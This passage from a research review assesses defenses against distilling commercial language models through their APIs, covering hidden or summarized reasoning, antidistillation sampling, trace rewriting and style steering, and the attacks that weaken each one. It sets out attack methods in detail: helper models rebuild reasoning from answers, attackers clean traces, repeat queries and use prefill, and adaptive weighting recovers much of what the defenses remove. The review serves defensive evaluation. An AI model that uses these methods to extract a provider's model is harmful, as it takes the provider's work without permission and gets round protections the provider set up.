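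The true traces are not a perfect upper limit either. When the helper had learned from R1's traces, Llama reached 62.0% on MATH500 with reasoning written from answers alone, compared with 59.6% with the true traces. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends and backtracking in real traces, which the helper's versions mostly leave out. An attacker who had R1's traces could clean them up in the same way, so the protection ceiling is a little higher than the last row of the table implies.

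### What the target model contributed

The reasoning the helper writes is a garbling, in Blackwell's sense, of the answers and summaries it came from, so it can't contain more information about the target model than they do. Training on it helps partly because students learn poorly from bare answers and partly because the helper adds knowledge from other models. Only the part that depends on the target model's output counts as stealing from it.

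To separate the two, let A stand for the attacker's own models and data. The target model's contribution is

V(answers, A, q) − V(A)

where V(A) is the best student the attacker could train without calling the API at all. This extends the earlier option of declining to train, because the attacker can now also train on an open model's traces.

In the next table, the target model is GPT-5.4 mini. "Best without the API" is the higher of the scores for the untrained student and the student trained on the open model's traces.

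| Attacker's open model | Student | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Best without the API | 71.2% | 48.8% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Small | Written from summaries and answers | 73.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% | 16.8% |
| R1 | Best without the API | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 | Written from summaries and answers | 76.0% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 19.9% |
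| R1 | Written from answers | 71.8% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 16.6% |

GPT-5.4 mini contributes at most 3.8 points, for Qwen on MATH500, which is much less than the paper's headline comparisons suggest. One compares Llama's 52.4% on MATH500 with 16.4% for training on summaries and answers. But Llama scored 42.1% before any training, and 59.6% after training on R1's traces, which anyone can obtain. Another compares Qwen's 31.6% on JEEBench with 19.7% for training on the small model's traces, but Qwen scored 28.3% untrained. Without summaries, the attack never beat training on R1's own traces.

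Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong open model can make the attack unnecessary. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini, scoring 87.1% on JEEBench compared with GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%. They expect the attack to be worthwhile when the target model is far better than any model the attacker has.

Their R1 experiment comes closest to that situation, because the small open model scored only 32.6% on JEEBench. R1's summaries and answers raised each student's JEEBench score about eight points above what the attacker could reach alone. Answers without summaries added at most 1.4 points on either test. Even these results may overstate the attack's strength, because the small model was distilled from R1 and had already learned from its style of reasoning.

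More queries could increase GPT-5.4 mini's contribution. With R1 as the open model, Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 with 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini and 80.8% with 15,000. Ten thousand queries cost $173. To show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini, one would have to compare these results with those from training on 15,000 of R1's own traces.

The attack did little to improve programming. Llama's LiveCodeBench score fell from 13.1% to 8.8% when R1 was the target model and the helper had learned from the small model. It also fell, to 9.8%, with R1's true traces, so this student was learning nothing useful about code from either set of traces. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a student trained on reasoning from the same kind of attack scored 3.7% on another programming test. That result comes from a single run by a researcher who was promoting a competing method and a data service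 built on it.

### Summaries from three commercial models

Allouah and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student directly on commercial models' summaries, without a helper to expand them. They tested it on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and the harder ones in MATH.

| Student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
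| Gemini 3 Flash summaries | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 summaries | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini summaries | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On GSM8K, the summaries seem to help a great deal. A summary that works through a simple problem may contain every step a small student needs. On MATH, where a summary leaves out more of the work, the gain over questions and answers alone is only one to five points.

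The experiment shows that summaries are good training material, but an attacker could have achieved much of these gains with material about as good, without calling a commercial API. In the same paper, the same kind of student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH after training on full traces from an open 7-billion-parameter model. Only Claude's summaries led to a higher score on MATH, and no summaries led to a higher score on GSM8K.

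### A stronger attack on the same answers

Attackers can gain more from answers alone as helpers get better at writing the missing reasoning. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one helper to write reasoning for any target model without needing reasoning summaries. The helper saw genuine traces from four open model families alongside imitations written for the same question and reply, and learned to prefer the genuine ones.

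They also reran the attack by Zhang and colleagues without summaries, using a smaller helper than the original. The student was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the replies came from a DeepSeek model:

| Student trained on | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Reasoning from the older attack | 28.5% | 17.0% |
| Reasoning from the newer attack | 57.9% | 33.2% |
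| DeepSeek's true traces | 49.3% | 23.0% |

A provider who relied on the older attack would have put the floor on GSM8K at 28.5%, but the newer attack doubles that figure using the same replies.

In an attack on GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial model, the helper's written reasoning improved the student by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 6.4 on MATH500, compared with training on the unaltered visible replies. This comparison measures the value of the helper, which learned from open models, not the value of GPT-5.6-Luna's replies.

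In another test, they held back one model family, MiMo, from the helper's training and then used it as a target. The resulting student scored 49.6% on GSM8K and 22.6% on MATH500. A student trained on open traces from Kimi, one of the four families the attacker already had, scored 56.9% and 27.2%, so the attacker did not need MiMo, at least for mathematics.

Part of the improvement over the untrained student probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, this student scored 0.2% on a science test with four choices per question, where guessing would give about 25%. It evidently wasn't giving answers in a format that could be scored, and it could have learned to do so from any of the training sets.

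Written reasoning can also do harm. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write two sets of its own training data for 935 mathematics problems. It solved each problem unaided for the first set, then for the second it saw the correct answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so both sets would pass an ordinary quality check.

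Training on the unaided solutions left the model at 95.1% on MATH500, about where it started. Training on the reasoning written toward a known answer lowered it to 78.9%. On olympiad-level AIME problems, the difference was 27 points. The model had often stated the answer near the start and then justified it, which is not useful practice for problems whose answer is unknown.

Most of the harm came from the instruction to justify the answer. When the model was instructed to derive a solution first, its MATH500 score recovered to 90.7%, even though the answer was still provided. This may explain why helpers that have learned from genuine traces do better than a model that is given an answer and asked to explain it. It also means that an attempt to use answers may fail because of a fault in the attacker's method rather than because the answers contain too little information.

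### Asking for the steps

An attacker can also ask the target model to explain its answer. The explanation may serve the same purpose as the hidden trace, even though the trace itself stays hidden.

In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) first request a brief solution, then ask about each step in a separate query. The target model derives the step again, checks it and corrects any mistakes. They then train a student model on the assembled explanations. Across two target models, two student models and four tests of mathematics and programming, this approach beat three published methods in 14 of 16 comparisons, and a single request for a full explanation in all 16.

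The extra detail requires more queries. A solution with five steps takes six calls instead of one, and a fair estimate of the floor has to count the extra calls. But for a given number of calls, the floor also depends on which questions the provider will answer. A tutoring service needs a model that will explain any step on request, and its questions may look just like the attacker's.

### Practice after copying

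Most tests of these defenses measure the student right after it finishes copying. A company building a competitive model would usually then train the student with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that this step can remove most of the advantage of training on true traces.

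The first experiment used an open target model, so that training on its true reasoning traces could be compared with training on reconstructed ones. A small, ordinary language model with no special training for the task expanded summaries and answers into longer reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter Llama student trained on this reconstructed reasoning did worse at first than one trained on the true traces. After reinforcement learning, the two were about equal on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning.

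Copying makes a student able to solve more problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes those successes reliable. Rough reasoning can be good enough for the copying stage because the student only needs to succeed sometimes.

The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, for which the researchers had also obtained full traces through a weakness they reported to the companies. The attack used the summaries that the APIs return to every customer. Replacing traces with summaries gave little or no lasting protection against this kind of attacker. It isn't clear how far the result extends, because the student models had at most 3 billion parameters, all the tests were in mathematics, and the targets were not the companies' most capable models. Because all the attacks used summaries, they also don't show that an attack could succeed with answers alone.

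Answers can also guide reinforcement learning more directly. Hong and colleagues tested a rubric method that uses answers this way and needs none of the target model's hidden reasoning.

### What hiding the reasoning still protects

When the attacker can't add a long course of reinforcement learning, training on the target's full traces usually works better than training on a helper model's traces. On MATH500, for example, Llama improved more with R1's traces than with those from a helper trained on the small open model's output. Hiding the traces also forces the attacker to obtain a helper, collect examples of open reasoning to train it, and generate thousands of long texts. This is a real burden for an individual but a small one for a company that already trains language models, and a helper like the one Shen and colleagues built can be reused against other targets.

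Summaries have the separate benefit of keeping secrets out of view. A trace may repeat passwords or access keys that the model memorized, and Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly prevent such leaks. A helper can write reasoning that teaches a student equally well, but it cannot recover a password that appears in neither the summary nor the answer.

A provider could lower the answer-only floor by making the answers themselves less informative, but this would also hurt customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. An attacker who wants to train a better theorem prover might send the same request, and leaving out steps would make the reply less useful to both.

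## Altering the reasoning while keeping the answer

Some defenses still show the reasoning trace but reword it so that a student model learns less from it, while trying to keep the final answer correct. The text-only floor doesn't limit these defenses, because they alter the text that a text-only attacker collects.

If the answers stay the same, an attacker can discard the altered trace and train on the answers alone. Showing an altered trace therefore can't protect a model better than showing none, and the only reason to show one is that customers find it useful. The attacker can also keep the untrained student, whose score is V₀, so experiments need to report scores for both an answer-only student and an untrained one.

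### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method that most later papers use as a baseline. It changes how the target model picks each token, favoring tokens that would make a student worse. The provider can't see the attacker's student, so it estimates the effect using its own small model, called the proxy student.

Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on a set of held-out problems. Training the proxy on a token moves θ by a small step η in the direction that makes the token more likely. To a first approximation, the error then changes by

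Δ(token) = η ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log s(token; θ)⟩

where s is the proxy's probability for the token, and the angle brackets multiply the two gradients entry by entry and add up the results. A negative value means that the token would help the proxy.

Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. But the same product also gives the rate at which the token's log probability changes when the parameters move in the direction of ∇ℓ(θ). The provider can therefore estimate it for all tokens at once:

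1. Before serving any customers, compute g = ∇ℓ(θ) and save two copies of the proxy. The copy at θ + εg is slightly worse at the held-out problems, and the copy at θ − εg is slightly better.
2. At each position, run the target model and both copies on the text so far.
3. Score every token by Δ̂ = [log s(token; θ + εg) − log s(token; θ − εg)] / 2ε. A token that the better copy finds more likely gets a negative score, which acts as a penalty.
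4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to exp(log t(token) / T + λ Δ̂(token)), where t is the target model's probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defense.

Suppose the target model gives "so" a probability of 0.60, "then" 0.30 and "perhaps" 0.10, and the values of λΔ̂ are −0.5, 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. "Perhaps" now appears almost three times in ten draws instead of once, and everything the model writes afterward depends on which word was drawn.

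In the main tests, the target was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy was a smaller Qwen model, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The defense worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families. On GSM8K, it lowered the target's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, the target lost about four points, while the student fell from 52% to 40%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the target's accuracy by the same amount left the student at about 52%.

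At stronger settings, the student became less accurate than it was before training. On GSM8K this happened while the target model was still about 70% accurate, whereas raising the temperature had the same effect only once the target had dropped to 20%. Savani and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, but pushing the student below its untrained accuracy adds no protection, because the attacker can go back to the original student. At 70% accuracy, the service also gives its customers three times as many wrong answers as it did at 90%.

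### A student that weighs the traces

The student in those tests trained on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues compared this passive student with an adaptive one that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from. They describe the contest as a game. If v(y) measures how much a response y would help a student, the best move for each side, taking the other's as given, has a simple form:

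- The provider serves y with probability proportional to t(y) · exp(−λ v(y)).
- The attacker multiplies the weight of each response by exp(η v(y)).

If both sides measured v in the same way and η equaled λ, the two factors would cancel, and the student would in effect train on the original distribution. In practice, the attacker must estimate v and can only reweight responses that the API has returned.

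Measuring v by the gradient product above leads to antidistillation sampling. For a cheaper defense, they set v(y) = log t(y) − log s(y), which is large when the target model finds a response much more likely than the proxy does. With strength γ, the provider's rule becomes

t(y)^(1−γ) · s(y)^γ

rescaled to sum to 1. They call this Product-of-Experts, and apply it one token at a time. If the target model gives one token 0.90 and another 0.10, while the proxy gives each 0.50, a γ of 0.65 turns the target's 0.90 into 0.68. The method needs no gradients, and only one run of the proxy per token.

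The adaptive attacker sent no extra queries and did not change the text. The results were:

| Task and defense | Target model's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
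| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appeared to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points, but it lowered the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered accuracy for the provider's own customers. Product-of-Experts did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's accuracy by seven points and the service's by almost six.

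On MATH, a passive student scored 9.0% after training on traces from antidistillation sampling, but the same kind of student scored 11.3% after training on only questions and answers. An attacker could therefore remove about two of the six points of claimed protection by deleting the traces. Against the adaptive student, fewer than two points of protection remain, which is not much more than the variation between runs. On GSM8K, training on only questions and answers gave just 3.4%, so deleting the traces would not help the attacker there.

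The strength of antidistillation sampling, λ, is also hard to set. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with one half its size and kept the same λ, the target model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. They had to halve λ to bring accuracy back to 82%, and the adaptive student then reached 52% again. Product-of-Experts was less sensitive to this change. The target scored 78% with the smaller proxy and no retuning.

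### Cleaner text, more queries and one API feature

Libon and colleagues attacked antidistillation sampling using the original models and the same 5,231 GSM8K problems. They concentrated on five strengths that each left the target model at least 70% accurate. In the original test, the attacker asks each question once and trains on the raw text. At the top of this range, a loss of about 20 points for the target came with a loss of about 40% for the student. They then gave the attacker more to work with:

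| Attacker | Queries | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on the raw text | 5,231 | Below the untrained student at the higher strengths |
| Cleans the text first | 5,231 | Above the untrained student at all five strengths |
| Also repeats some questions | 10,462 or more | Almost as high as without the defense at the three lowest strengths |
| Also uses prefill | Up to 20,924 | About five points higher again, and close to the undefended result at all five strengths |

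Cleaning works because much of the damage appears alongside correct reasoning. In one trace in the paper, the model solves a problem about walking a dog, correctly answers 72 minutes, and then fills line after line with "xD". This may explain why Allouah and colleagues gained less from a cruder filter. They discarded whole traces that contained obvious garbage, which raised the passive student's accuracy under antidistillation sampling by less than three points.

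Repeating questions costs money, but the defense gives honest customers a reason to do it too. A customer who needs a right answer will ask again after a wrong one, and wrong answers become more common as the defense gets stronger. Libon and colleagues argue that a fair test should allow the attacker at least as many queries as such a customer would need. With that budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defense strengths too. However, their attackers had an advantage because they knew the correct answers and could tell which questions to repeat. Identifying those questions is easy with a published set of school problems but harder with open-ended work.

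At the weaker settings, antidistillation sampling roughly doubles the attacker's cost. This is less than the fourfold increase from Reverse Sigmoid on CIFAR-10, and antidistillation sampling also slows the service and produces more wrong answers.

Prefill helps the attacker because the defense does most of its damage where the target model's next token is uncertain. When the caller supplies the beginning of a response, the rest becomes more predictable. The provider can disable prefill, so its effect is more relevant to API configuration than to how well the defense can perform at its best.

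### Rewriting the finished trace

Changing the text as the model writes it tends to spoil the answer. A provider can avoid this by letting the model finish, then rewriting the trace and keeping the answer. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used a second language model, with 120 billion parameters, to do the rewriting. To find a good instruction for it, they had another model propose candidates and kept those that most harmed three small proxy student models. The winning instruction was to use obscure, formal and highly technical language that a layperson would struggle to follow.

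The target was the same 7-billion-parameter model as in the tests of antidistillation sampling. After rewriting, its accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and from 64.8% to 87.1% on MATH, because the much larger rewriter corrected its mistakes. The students did very badly:

| Task and student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
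| GSM8K, Llama, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| MATH, Llama, 1 billion | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| MATH, Llama, 3 billion | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| MATH, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Ma and colleagues included the last column to show that an attacker gains nothing by discarding the rewritten traces. The column also shows that in five of the six cases, this attacker would have ended up with a weaker student if the provider had returned only the answer, so the provider gains almost nothing by serving the traces.

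The most likely reason is that the rewriting removed most of the reasoning, at least on GSM8K. Allouah and colleagues examined the 5,231 pairs of traces the team released for that task. The median length had fallen from 240 words to two, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer, so a student trained on them is close to one trained only on answers.

The attacks in the paper did not take advantage of this. One paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, and the other gave more weight to the key steps in each trace. Both made the students worse. Paraphrasing lowered the Qwen student's GSM8K accuracy from 13.6% to 6.4%, about the level of training on answers alone. An attacker would skip a step that makes the student worse, so this result is weak evidence that the defense is robust. A more promising attack would keep only the answers from the rewritten traces and have a helper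 model write new reasoning to fit them, as Zhang and colleagues did with hidden traces.

The size of the rewriter also matters. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. When the target model rewrote its own reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama student reached 30.2% on GSM8K instead of 8.6%. When the 120-billion-parameter model was both target and rewriter, the student reached 19.9%.

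Ma and colleagues also tested the defense on students that were already capable, and concluded that it holds up as students get stronger. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters fell from 95.3% on GSM8K to 43.9% after training on rewritten traces. But before training it was already more accurate than the target, which scored 88.8%, so there was little to steal on this task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 48.1% to 15.5% on MATH, where the target was more accurate than the student. The comparison omits that student's score after training on the original traces, which is needed to tell whether the defense protected anything there.

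Rewriting can also mark a model's output. In a separate experiment, the rewriter hid a secret phrase and its completion in 10% of the traces, so that a student trained on them would complete the phrase when prompted. Twenty test queries detected a copied model at least 99% of the time, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. The mark barely changed the students' accuracy, and paraphrasing did not remove it. But an attacker who collects only answers would miss the mark, because it is in the traces.

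### Answer first, edit afterward

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-then-Edit*, use a more elaborate kind of rewriting that needs no large second model:

1. A small language model reduces the trace to a list of short claims and notes which claims depend on which.
2. A program merges neighboring claims into blocks, so that separate steps run together.
3. The target model writes the blocks up as dense, formal prose, with instructions to leave out intermediate calculations. The original answer goes at the end.

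In one example, the problem is to count the paws on the ground when half of 12 dogs stand on their back legs. The first two stages turn seven steps into three blocks. The last stage does not always follow its instructions, and the finished trace for this problem still contains every calculation.

The target model's accuracy stays at 90.7% on GSM8K because the method copies its answers. Four students scored between 5% and 19% with the edited traces, down from between 35% and 74% with the original ones. The 3-billion-parameter Llama student, for example, fell from 66.3% to 19.0%. In the same test, antidistillation sampling reduced this student's score only to 28.4% and lowered the target model's accuracy by 19 points.

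Three of the four students scored below chance (about 10%) on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. As with the image classifiers pushed below chance, the points lost below that level don't hurt a thief, who could score about 10% by guessing.

Li and colleagues report no scores for an untrained student or one trained only on answers. Their students, target and training settings largely match those of Ma and colleagues, so the answer-only scores in the table above give a rough estimate of the missing baseline. The 19.0% is well above the 5.2% for answers alone, which suggests that students still learn something from the edited traces. Li and colleagues also tested no adaptive attack, so it is unknown how much more a determined attacker could extract from the traces.

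Both papers also tested DOGe (defensive output generation), a defense from 2025. It retrains the last layer of the target model so that its text differs as much as possible from what proxy students would write, while its answers stay correct. It did little in either comparison. On GSM8K, Ma and colleagues measured losses of four to six points for the students and six for the target model. Li and colleagues found no loss for the target and one to four points for the students. Both teams were promoting a rival method, so they had no strong reason to tune DOGe well. But the students trained on the text without altering it, and an adaptive attacker could only shrink their losses.

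### Defenses meant to go unnoticed

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, try to damage the training data without arousing suspicion. They alter the style of a response by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations as it writes. To find the vector for a style, they have the model answer 200 problems plainly and again in that style, then average the difference between the activations. At each token, the activation x becomes

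x′ = x + α ‖x‖ v

where v is the style vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. There are four styles. The model may think aloud, wander off into an unrelated problem, follow a false lead before correcting itself, or write in heavy jargon. The style can change from one request to the next, so that an attacker can't learn to recognize a single pattern.

The method adds very little computing time and, according to the paper, has only a small effect on the target model's accuracy. Its effect on students is also modest. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as the target, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 9% to 11% for three of the four students and by 6% to 7% for the strongest. Some styles do more harm alone than in the mixture, and digressions alone lowered one student's accuracy by as much as 32%.

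Paraphrasing the traces with an older program did not help the attacker, but having a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite them in plain, consistent prose did. The styles that had done the most damage became especially easy to learn from once rewritten, apparently because the long, rambling originals contained plenty of detail for the model to keep. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that an attacker who rewrites traces this way can substantially undermine the defense.

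The experiment doesn't show how much of the recovered accuracy came from the target model. The rewriter was larger than the target, and an attacker who has it could also train a student on the rewriter's own solutions. As with the helpers that write missing reasoning, the result would have to be compared with that of a student trained only on the output of the attacker's own models.

The attack also suggests that paraphrasing may have failed against Ma and colleagues' traces because the paraphraser was too weak. A weak paraphraser changes words and may break up the reasoning, while a capable language model can recognize an argument and restate it clearly. Even a capable model can't restore missing steps, so it should work better on traces with added digressions than on traces cut to a few words.

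One argument for a hidden defense is that the provider can keep serving a suspected thief, who pays for worthless data, instead of closing the account. But the thief can train a small student on each batch before buying the next, and compare it with students trained on the answers alone or on cleaned text. Like the attacker who chooses between probability vectors and labels, the thief only has to keep whichever student scores best, and doesn't need to recognize the defense.

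For the same reason, being hard to detect is not enough. Libon and colleagues describe another 2026 defense, TraceGuard, whose evaluation tests whether an attacker can recognize the altered traces rather than whether an attacker can overcome them. Fang and colleagues' logit matrix also has not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

### Which floors the papers report

Few papers report both an untrained student and an answer-only student:

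| Paper | Strongest attack tried | Untrained student | Answer-only student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues | Direct training | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Allouah and colleagues | Weighting traces by usefulness | Yes | Yes |
| Libon and colleagues | Cleaning, repeated queries and prefill | Yes | Not in the main experiments |
| Ma and colleagues | Paraphrasing, or weighting key steps | For two capable students | Yes |
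| Li and colleagues | Direct training | No | No |
| Ngo and Chattopadhyay | Rewriting by a language model | Not in the main experiments | Not in the main experiments |

Even the reported floors may be too low. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored only 0.8% on GSM8K. Savani and colleagues found that such models do very badly without guidance, so they showed theirs a few worked examples before testing it. An attacker can easily do the same, so the score with examples is the better estimate of V₀.

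The answer-only students trained without the kind of written reasoning that helped Shen and colleagues' student so much. The gain from adding it might be smaller here, because the replies in their test contained more than a single number. But until someone runs such an attack on rewritten traces, the 6% to 14% that Ma and colleagues' students scored on GSM8K is only a lower estimate of what a thief could get.

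### The cost to people who read the reasoning

A customer who wants only the answer loses little when the provider alters the reasoning trace, but would lose nothing if the provider hid the trace. The customers who matter for these defenses are those who read the reasoning, perhaps to learn a method or to check a result before relying on it.

In several papers, language models graded the altered traces. Ma and colleagues used a five-point scale for coherence, naturalness and readability on 150 MATH problems. The original traces averaged 4.0, Ma and colleagues' own rewritten traces 3.8, antidistillation sampling 2.7 and DOGe 2.4. These grades don't cover the GSM8K data, where many of the rewritten traces had shrunk to a few words. Li and colleagues found that naturalness fell by at most 6% with their own method and by 27% to 47% with antidistillation sampling. Unlike Ma and colleagues, they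 found DOGe's text largely natural.

A rewritten trace can sound natural and still be of little use to a reader. Both rewriting methods explicitly instruct the model to write prose that non-specialists will find hard to follow, and Li and colleagues also tell it to suppress intermediate steps. A pupil trying to understand a solution needs those steps as much as a student model does. The rewritten trace is also not the one the target model produced while reaching its answer, so someone reading it to find where the model went wrong may be looking at an argument composed afterward.

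Allouah and colleagues used a more relevant test, which measured whether a reader could identify and check each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces, and its scores agreed fairly well with a person's on a sample of 30. Product-of-Experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling did, and stayed closer to the undefended model. This is the best argument for Product-of-Experts, because it gave only a few points of protection against an adaptive student.

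A provider could spare honest readers by altering the traces only for suspected thieves, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose. They assume a detector that can identify these users but did not build one. When they simulated an imperfect detector, student models got clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training responses were altered, and barely got worse at 50% or less. The detector would therefore have to catch most of a thief's queries, even when they come from many accounts. Any honest customer it flagged would get digressions and false starts, with no sign that the provider had added them.
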